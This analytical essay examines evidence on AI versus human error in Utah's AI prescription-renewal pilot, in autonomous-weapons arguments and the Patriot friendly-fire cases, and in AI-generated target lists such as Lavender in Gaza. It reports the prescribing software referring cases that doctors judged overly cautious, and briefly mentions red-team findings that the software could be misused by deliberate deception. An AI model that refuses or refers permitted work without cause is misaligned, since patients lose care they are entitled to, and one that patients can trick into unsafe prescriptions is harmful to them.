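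Doctors and software can also agree on the wrong answer, because the pilot's reviewing doctors work from information that the AI has gathered. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, a new kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, they are missing from both the AI's decision and the doctor's review, and the case counts as agreement. The Office conceded in its memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

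The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, added that reviewers may trust the software's recommendation too readily. It asked for an evaluation that counts missed clinical problems, medication errors, and wrong approvals and refusals.

The phases are too small to rule out rare serious errors. If doctors found no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or one renewal in 83, by the rule of three. A further 1,000 clean cases in phase two would lower that limit to 0.24 percent. Both limits assume that the reviewers would recognise an error. Since the 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, doctors might review many of the drugs once or not at all.

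Phase three would miss most rare errors. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month and five are seriously wrong. A 10 percent sample has a 59 percent chance of including none of them, and a 5 percent sample has a 77 percent chance. Even when the sample includes one, the patient may already have been taking the drug for weeks.

### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in results the state published in May 2026, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

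| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **Software referred the case** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor called the referral overly cautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals on first review, compared with 99.2 percent in the urgent-care study. If the published rate for referrals applies to all referrals, the software and the first doctor agreed in about 85 percent of all cases.

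The state also reported a more favourable figure, that at least one of two doctors approved 97 percent of recommended renewals. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9 percent of them, the same rate as the first doctors, about 83 percent of recommended renewals would have had two approvals.

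The second doctor sided with the software in about two thirds of the disputed cases, so some of the 9 percent reflects differences between doctors. Neither doctor approved 3 percent of the recommended renewals, but these are not necessarily errors, because the doctors may only have needed another answer from the patient. The state rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors thought many referrals unnecessary. That would save patients trouble and probably raise the agreement rate. However, the agreement rate counts a needless referral and a wrong approval equally, even though the first wastes some of a patient's time and the second can put them in hospital. A retuned system would also differ from the one the doctors had checked.

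Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments behind these numbers, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, had criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review of the data.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page of updates, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This record reflects the software and a doctor together, because a doctor had approved every renewal. It also depends on someone reporting harm. The agreement obliges Doctronic to disclose any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient with a bleeding ulcer may not think to tell the company, and the patient's usual doctor may not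 connect the ulcer to the renewal. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their usual doctor about a renewal, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts.

An outside team also tried to break the system and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the release of controlled drugs. Agreement rates among honest patients don't measure the risk of deliberate misuse. Deceiving the software could also yield more prescriptions than deceiving one doctor, because anyone who learns the trick could use it until the company fixes the fault.

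### A doctor's renewal or no renewal at all

The argument for the pilot is that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's application. Renewals also take up doctors' time.

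These figures overstate what faster renewals could achieve. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths a year. About one in a hundred Americans lives in Utah, so the state's share would be fewer than 400 deaths. Pavelle's 30 percent includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom quicker renewals won't help much. The pilot also serves only people who already have a prescription from a doctor.

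Utah's officials made a stronger argument that comparing the software with a doctor who studies the full record would hold it to a standard that ordinary care often misses. A covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval.

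The officials also saw limits to this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Utah's emergency refills are a stopgap, covering 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A chatbot can't examine the patient, doesn't know them, and may renew the same drug repeatedly.

Some of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and others would have gone without their medicine. Whether the pilot reduces harm depends on how many are in each group. In an invented example, 10 in 1,000 patients come to harm over a year when a doctor renews their drug, 12 in 1,000 when the software does, and 30 in 1,000 when nobody does. Without the software, 11 of every 1,000 users would come to harm if 50 of them had no renewal, and 14 would if 200 had none, compared with 12 when the software renews for everyone. At these rates, the software does less harm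 overall if more than one user in ten would otherwise have had no renewal.

Nobody has published that proportion for Utah. The agreement's benchmarks include approval rates, customer satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, but not what patients would have done without the service. The Office acknowledged that it did not know how people who choose the service differ from other patients, and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

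The case for phase three, the last step of the pilot, has to rest on a comparison with phase one, not with "no renewal." Phase one already lets a patient apply at any hour without an appointment, and a doctor still decides. Moving to phase three would save the doctor's time and spare the patient the wait for approval, but it would remove the review in which doctors questioned 9 percent of the software's recommendations.

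The Office's reasoning mixed up the phases. It considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth visit. It chose to have the company recommend these and let patients decline, partly because a doctor reviews every renewal in phase one, although that protection is gone in phase three. The memorandum also states that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but proposes blood tests before the software may renew certain blood thinners and a diuretic.

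### The objections and the interests behind them

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, singled out blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

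The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Officials later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and set up a joint working group with the board. In slides for the board, the State of Utah also listed third-party validation of the data and clearer liability terms as improvements.

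The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". Adam Meier, a supporter of AI prescribing at the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template many state bills on licensing medical AI follow, told Perrone that resistance to AI prescribing comes mainly from fears about jobs and income. Doctors do have a financial stake, since an expiring prescription brings patients in for a visit. But doctors also use that visit to offer preventive care and notice new problems, so the financial motive doesn't make the medical argument wrong.

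That explanation does not fit some critics well. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group with no medical practices to protect, backed the board's call for suspension in May. On the other side, Doctronic earns money from renewals and hopes to add more drugs, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. The state denies any interest in a company's success, but it announced the pilot as a "groundbreaking partnership" and is also evaluating it.

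*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), published in the journal *Health Affairs*' online forum, makes the most developed objection. Bressman accepts that renewing a stable drug is low-risk and well suited to automation, but he objects that companies are choosing their own benchmarks, persuading a regulator that these are adequate and promising to study performance later. He compares this to American medicine before national standards for training doctors, when anyone's remedy could reach the market. He wants a licensing system for AI, with tests for known weaknesses such as inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear. He had already proposed such a system, so he has a position to defend, but his criticism of the evidence holds whether or not licensing is the right remedy.

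### Doctor or device

US states license people to practise medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including some software. Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as medical practice, which puts it under state control. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored Utah's law, summarised this view as "doctor, not device". But Bressman argues that software used this way is a device under FDA guidance.

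Utah could waive only its own rules. The agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The company's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought it. The FDA said it had authorised no AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation, and it has not stopped the pilot. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, and Bressman takes the bill as a sign that current law is unsettled. It was still in committee when he wrote in April.

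The classification determines who sees safety evidence before patients are exposed. A device maker would normally answer to the FDA, and a new doctor has to pass national examinations and satisfy a state board. Doctronic went through neither process. Instead, Utah's AI office and licensing division filled both roles, with advice from the medical professionals they chose to consult.

### Expansion in late 2026

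Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, so a doctor was approving every renewal. Its first 12 months ran until late October, with one extension of up to a year available.

The state had meanwhile authorised more pilots. Legion Health renews some psychiatric medicines, with a doctor reviewing the first 250 requests. In October, Nolla Health received permission to let its AI write first prescriptions for acne, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names a fourth company, August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Arizona, Texas and Wyoming have created or are preparing similar programmes for suspending rules.

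Nolla's terms are stricter in one respect. To move to the next stage, it needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement at first reading would not have met Nolla's target. But Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients. Even if none of them had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by the rule of three.

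## The argument that autonomous weapons would spare civilians

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Advocates say such weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because soldiers get frightened, angry and tired. They are comparing the weapons with real soldiers rather than ideal ones, just as Utah's officials compared their software with the hurried care that patients often get rather than with an ideal doctor. The best-known version of this argument comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

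### Arkin's case

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war. He argues that they could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Those laws require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. He gives six reasons:

1. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
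2. It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
3. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment.
4. It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the habit people have under stress of fitting new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the *USS Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
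6. Working beside soldiers, it could report their abuses, and its presence might deter them.

A central claim is that autonomous weapons could wait longer than soldiers before firing. A soldier who waits to make sure that an approaching car is harmless may die if it is not, whereas a commander can accept the loss of a robot. However, this is a reason to add robots to a unit, not to remove its soldiers.

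For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relies mainly on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of troops deployed to Iraq.

| Survey answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

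About 10 percent of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating a noncombatant, which fits Arkin's claim that emotion causes some of the harm.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of what the law requires, but it does not measure how many civilians they kill. It defined "mistreating" as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. It also has no data on machines, so it supports only the claim that people cause harm.

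Some of Arkin's other evidence suggests that replacing soldiers with robots could endanger civilians. He cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15 percent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned that figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, their reluctance probably protects some civilians. A robot would have no such reluctance unless someone programmed it in. Arkin also hopes to remove motives such as revenge and genocide, but commanders can have these motives too, and they would give the robots their orders.

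Arkin acknowledges that engineers would still have to turn the laws of war into rules a machine can apply, build sensors and software that can tell a fighter from a civilian, and make clear who is responsible for the machine's actions. He writes that it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. The US Army Research Office paid for part of the work, as he notes in a later essay.

### The US government's version

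The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, opens with an analogy to driverless cars and medical AI. If such technologies can save lives in peacetime, it argues, countries should consider how they might do so in war. It lists five possible benefits:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves when they are no longer needed;
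- software that helps commanders notice civilians;
- better forecasts of the damage an attack will do;
- automatic identification, tracking and engagement of targets;
- less need for troops to fire back immediately in self-defence.

Most of the examples involve a person choosing the target. In one, US aircraft flew hundreds of missions against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Fewer bombs mean fewer stray ones, so guidance probably protects civilians. But aircrews chose the target with both kinds of bomb, so the example doesn't compare a person with a machine. Better guidance also doesn't correct a badly chosen target. If an army mistakes a family's house for a command post, a more accurate bomb is more likely to kill the family.

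The best example of a weapon acting by itself is a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It has seconds to act and its targets are objects, so the case for letting it fire is much like the case for the F-16's automatic pull-up. That case gives little support to letting a machine decide which people to attack.

The paper concludes that countries should encourage these technologies "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" them. The United States repeated the five benefits in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) at the talks. Most of these benefits would still be possible under a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, since self-destructing shells and software that spots civilians don't require such weapons.

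### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

The combat record of Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, offers a test of these hopes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept missiles in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted very high risks. The Army at first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each interception.

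During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this partly to very broad classification criteria, which covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer Patriot's electronic identification signal, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew could not see. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew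 had a limited picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had acted within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After that, units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed when radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at the nonexistent missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

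Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack without a person starting or confirming the attack. The Tornado's destruction was not autonomous by that standard, because the crew launched the missile. The F/A-18 case came much closer to autonomy, because the officer whose order triggered the shot did not know the order would have that effect.

### What the review concluded about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It blamed the aircraft losses on poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems and the way the Army operated Patriot. Operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended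 more operator involvement and control, and changes to software, displays and training.

When real threats are rare, even very accurate software can have a high share of false alarms. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. With only nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, only about one alarm in 220 would be false. A crew that had learned to trust the software under those conditions would endanger friendly aircraft in a war with few missiles.

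Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the fault and crews had not learned of it in training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

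Arkin could fairly reply to the Patriot cases that an unmanned battery might have held its fire, since the crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves. But a battery also protects the troops behind it, so commanders won't always be willing to lose one. The cases cast more doubt on his hope that machines would avoid scenario fulfillment, because the software supplied the false scenario and the crew accepted it.

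The record is a limited test because the victims were aircrew, the software is more than 20 years old, and there was no battery without automation for comparison. Such a battery might have spared both aircraft, but people working by hand could not have stopped the missiles. Hawley still accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people. He also reported in 2017 that similar errors kept occurring in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

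### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians by mistake, there might be nobody to hold responsible. The programmers could not predict everything the machine would do, the commander would not control its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Since a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Sparrow later co-wrote the case for banning human driving, so he does not oppose all replacement of people by machines.

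In a later paper, *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow conceded that the philosophical grounds for calling these weapons evil in themselves are weaker than some critics have maintained, but he still found them strong enough to support a ban. In a 2018 paper excerpted by the Arms Control Association, the Red Cross warned that the loss of human agency and dignity and the spreading of moral responsibility might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people.

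In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, replies that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls every negative emotion. Real soldiers have biases, physical limits and fears, and Heller thinks it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law better than they do. He also argues that people, not machines, make the decision to kill, because a machine carries out targeting rules that people gave it.

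Heller argues that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks this gap in responsibility matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger.

He is more persuaded by the objection that governments will go to war more readily if machines reduce casualties. Fewer civilian deaths could have the same effect as fewer military ones. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths per war by 30 percent, the total would still rise if wars became more than about 43 percent more frequent (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Heller answers that most weapons of the past century have also made war easier. That is true, but it does not reduce the number of added deaths.

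In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, international law researcher Bo (2025) rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Bo points out that armed forces plan to combine people and machines, and some already use systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. Programmers' assumptions shape the software, and its output then shapes what operators do. As the Tornado case illustrates, it is often unclear whether the human or the machine made the mistake.

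Bo also argues that recognising objects is only part of obeying the law. Someone has to judge whether a person is surrendering, wounded or no longer taking part in the fighting, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. An existing gap in responsibility is a reason to reform the law, not to accept a second gap. Courts may have to ask whether commanders, programmers or the officials who approved a weapon could have foreseen the risk, because few of them will have intended the harm. When Bo wrote, no court had yet tried a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

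Her objection rules out comparing an isolated soldier with an isolated machine, but other comparisons are still possible. The Swedish breast-screening trial also mixed people and software, and it worked because it compared two complete ways of screening and counted the cancers each one missed. An army could in principle compare two ways of choosing targets by counting the civilians harmed under each.

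### Evidence from the battlefield

Such a comparison would need similar attacks under both arrangements, with someone outside the chain of command counting the civilian casualties. Neither Arkin nor the US paper offers one. According to Bo, statistics on human targeting errors were lacking as of 2025, so there was no baseline for judging a machine's errors. She also found that governments had not agreed on how many errors would make a weapon unlawful.

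It is difficult even to identify which attacks were autonomous. Heller says Russia's Lancet drone and Ukraine's Punisher can attack without human intervention, but that it is unclear whether either army has used them that way, because a person normally supervises them. Casualty figures for these drones would therefore reflect the weapon and its operators together.

Laboratory tests cannot easily fill the gap, because accuracy measured on one set of images may not hold in a new place, and in war the other side changes its behaviour to deceive the system. The claim that autonomous weapons will spare civilians is therefore still a forecast in Arkin's and Heller's arguments. The lack of data is also not evidence that the weapons would do more harm than soldiers.

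### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the reliability of autonomous weapons became part of a contract dispute. Anthropic already supplied its Claude AI models to the US military. In January the Pentagon asked to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

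Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot match the critical judgment of professional troops. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

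This reverses Arkin's comparison by treating the trained soldier as the safer choice, at least for now. Unlike Sparrow's objection, this argument would no longer hold if the technology became good enough. The statement gave no error rates for Claude or for soldiers, so it rests on the judgment of a developer that knows its product well but also has a reputation to protect. It was about general-purpose AI models and left open whether narrow systems such as missile defences are reliable.

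The Pentagon's public replies dealt mainly with who should decide. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that sided with the government, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That is a serious concern for a commander, but it does not rebut the claim that the models are unreliable. The military may be entitled to judge their reliability itself, but it would still need test results to do so.

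In late February and early March the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in August the US District Court for the Northern District of California set the designation aside. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of reasons "slim".

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, in a separate case. It held by two to one that the Secretary of War had acted within his powers, and found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In April the same court had refused to suspend the label because it did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.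 United States Department of War*. The cases were about the government's powers, so the rulings do not settle whether an AI model can be trusted to choose targets.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted in November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

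## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and in later wars

Anthropic's refusal concerned weapons that choose their own targets. Armies also use AI to suggest whom or what to attack, and an officer approves or rejects each suggestion. The officer is formally in charge, but one who has only seconds to decide and doesn't look at the evidence in effect leaves the choice to the software. Advocates say these systems find real targets more reliably than overworked analysts do, and so spare civilians.

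### How surveillance data becomes a ranked list

To build a system that proposes people as targets, analysts supply data on people they already believe to be militants. The software finds features that are more common among those people than among everyone else, then scores and ranks the rest of the population by how closely they match. Commanders choose a cutoff, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list.

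Viveros Álvarez (2024) writes in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that the data might include intercepted communications, social media connections, photographs and the places a person visits. A high score means someone resembles known militants, but a civilian can resemble them for innocent reasons, such as having gone to the same school.

The length of the list depends on the cutoff as much as on the number of enemies. Suppose 95 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring people are militants, but only 80 percent of the next 9,000 are. A list of the top 1,000 wrongly includes 50 people, and lowering the cutoff to take in all 10,000 raises that number to 1,850.

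Choosing the right target is a separate problem from hitting it. Civilians can die because a weapon misses, because it hits a misidentified person or building, or because it hits a real military target with civilians nearby. Better guidance reduces misses and better software might reduce misidentification, but neither changes how many civilian deaths a commander will accept.

### What journalists reported about Lavender

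On 3 April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza. Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he identified only by initials. According to Fortune (2024), they said Lavender scored people from 1 to 100, marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants and was right about 90 percent of the time.

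In an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024), one officer said that human staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man.

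If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. This calculation multiplies the first two terms of the total-harm formula, decisions and error rate. Both figures come from Abraham's sources, and 37,000 is the highest number they gave. The result estimates how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were killed, because being on the list did not always lead to a strike.

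The 90 percent figure must describe the people on the list, not everyone the system scored. In a population of 2 million that includes 30,000 militants, a system that classified 90 percent of militants and 90 percent of civilians correctly would mark 27,000 militants and 197,000 civilians. Patriot faced the same problem when real missiles were rare.

The figure also depends on what the army counted as a mistake. A copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database refers to what "are regarded as" errors, and says Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. The officers checking the names had to rely on the army's own intelligence, so where it was wrong, they would have counted a mistake as a success. Similarly, Utah's reviewing doctors could agree with the software when both lacked the same information.

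### The deaths the army reportedly accepted

Misidentification probably accounts for only part of the civilian toll. Nordot relays the officers' account that the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a low-level Hamas member and as many as 100 for a commander. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites a *Washington Post* investigation that reported a rise in the limit from one civilian to 15 for each high-level operative. The accounts differ on which rank the limit of 15 applied to, but both describe a large increase. These figures are for permitted deaths, and a given strike could kill fewer or more.

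The officers said the army usually bombed people at home, often at night, because they were easiest to find there. The Conversation describes a separate system, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted the army when a marked person returned home. Fortune reported that, according to the investigation, the software that estimated how many other people were in a house was often inaccurate.

Little can be learned about such a policy from the 90 percent figure, as an invented example shows. An army bombs 1,000 listed people at home, 100 of them wrongly listed. Each strike also kills five other civilians, so 5,100 civilians die in total. Software that never misidentified anyone would have prevented the 100 mistaken strikes and saved 600 people, about 12 percent of the total. The other 4,500 would still have died, because the army accepted those deaths when it approved the strikes.

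Nearly 15,000 Palestinians died in the first six weeks of the war, most of them women and children, according to Fortune. Nobody has published how many of them died in strikes on people flagged by Lavender.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claim. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the IDF said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described its information systems as tools that help analysts gather and assess intelligence from many sources. It also said it attacks only military targets and operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and examines exceptional incidents thoroughly.

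*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the IDF telling *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It adds that the IDF rejected "outright" any suggestion that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The IDF has also said that human analysts make the final decision on every target.

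Some of this is compatible with the officers' account. A database that combines intelligence on each person could also produce a score, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still made the final decision. The two sides contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant and whether analysts independently examined each name. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one could settle the second question, but the army has not released any.

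Outsiders have therefore had to choose between the accounts of anonymous officers and those of an institution defending itself. The day after the investigation appeared, White House spokesman John Kirby said the United States had not verified it, according to Dawn. The six officers' specific and consistent details are a reason to take them seriously, but six people cannot show how every unit worked.

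### The case for AI in targeting

AI could in principle protect civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that software could combine intelligence into a more rigorous picture of a potential target than analysts can alone. Larry Lewis, who advised the US State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software that challenged those assumptions would address that cause.

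Palantir, the US company behind the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, has built a tool that checks for civilians before a strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites. It always consults the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected sites. Commanders choose the size of the area, what other data to search and how many times to run the check. Because the register can be out of date, Palantir also sees a use for phone locations, recent photographs and aid workers' reports, which staff rarely have time to read. An officer confirms or rejects each sign of civilians that the AI finds.

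Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks such tools could improve armies' records. She also sees a conflict between the speed of AI and the time needed to assess who lives near a target.

David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, argues that delay also leads to deaths. In 2015, US planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. In Afghanistan, he said, strict rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asked how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that question. Deptula blamed policy, not a lack of technology, so faster software would not have removed the obstacle.

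Another retired officer, Houston Cantwell, gave an example of what a person can add. In 2010 he was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town when a US convoy came under fire from several buildings. The law of war would have allowed him to bomb the buildings. He held back because the shooting was doing little damage and bombs would have destroyed the surrounding homes, and a gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. Software that listed every lawful target would have included those buildings.

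How many lives AI could save depends on why civilians die. If misidentification causes half of civilian deaths and software prevents half of those, deaths fall by a quarter. This assumes the number of strikes stays the same, and a one-third increase would cancel the gain.

### More targets, more deaths

Armies often adopt these systems to strike more targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report on Habsora, or "the Gospel", an Israeli system that proposes buildings to bomb. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". According to the *Washington Post* investigation, Israel used AI tools to keep up the pace of bombing after it exhausted a list of Hamas targets that analysts had compiled over years.

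Suppose analysts working by hand approve 50 targets a month and get 20 percent of them wrong, which leads to 10 mistaken strikes. With software, the same staff approve 500 a month and get 10 percent wrong, which leads to 50. The army could truthfully report that its targeting had become more accurate, even though the number of mistaken strikes had grown fivefold.

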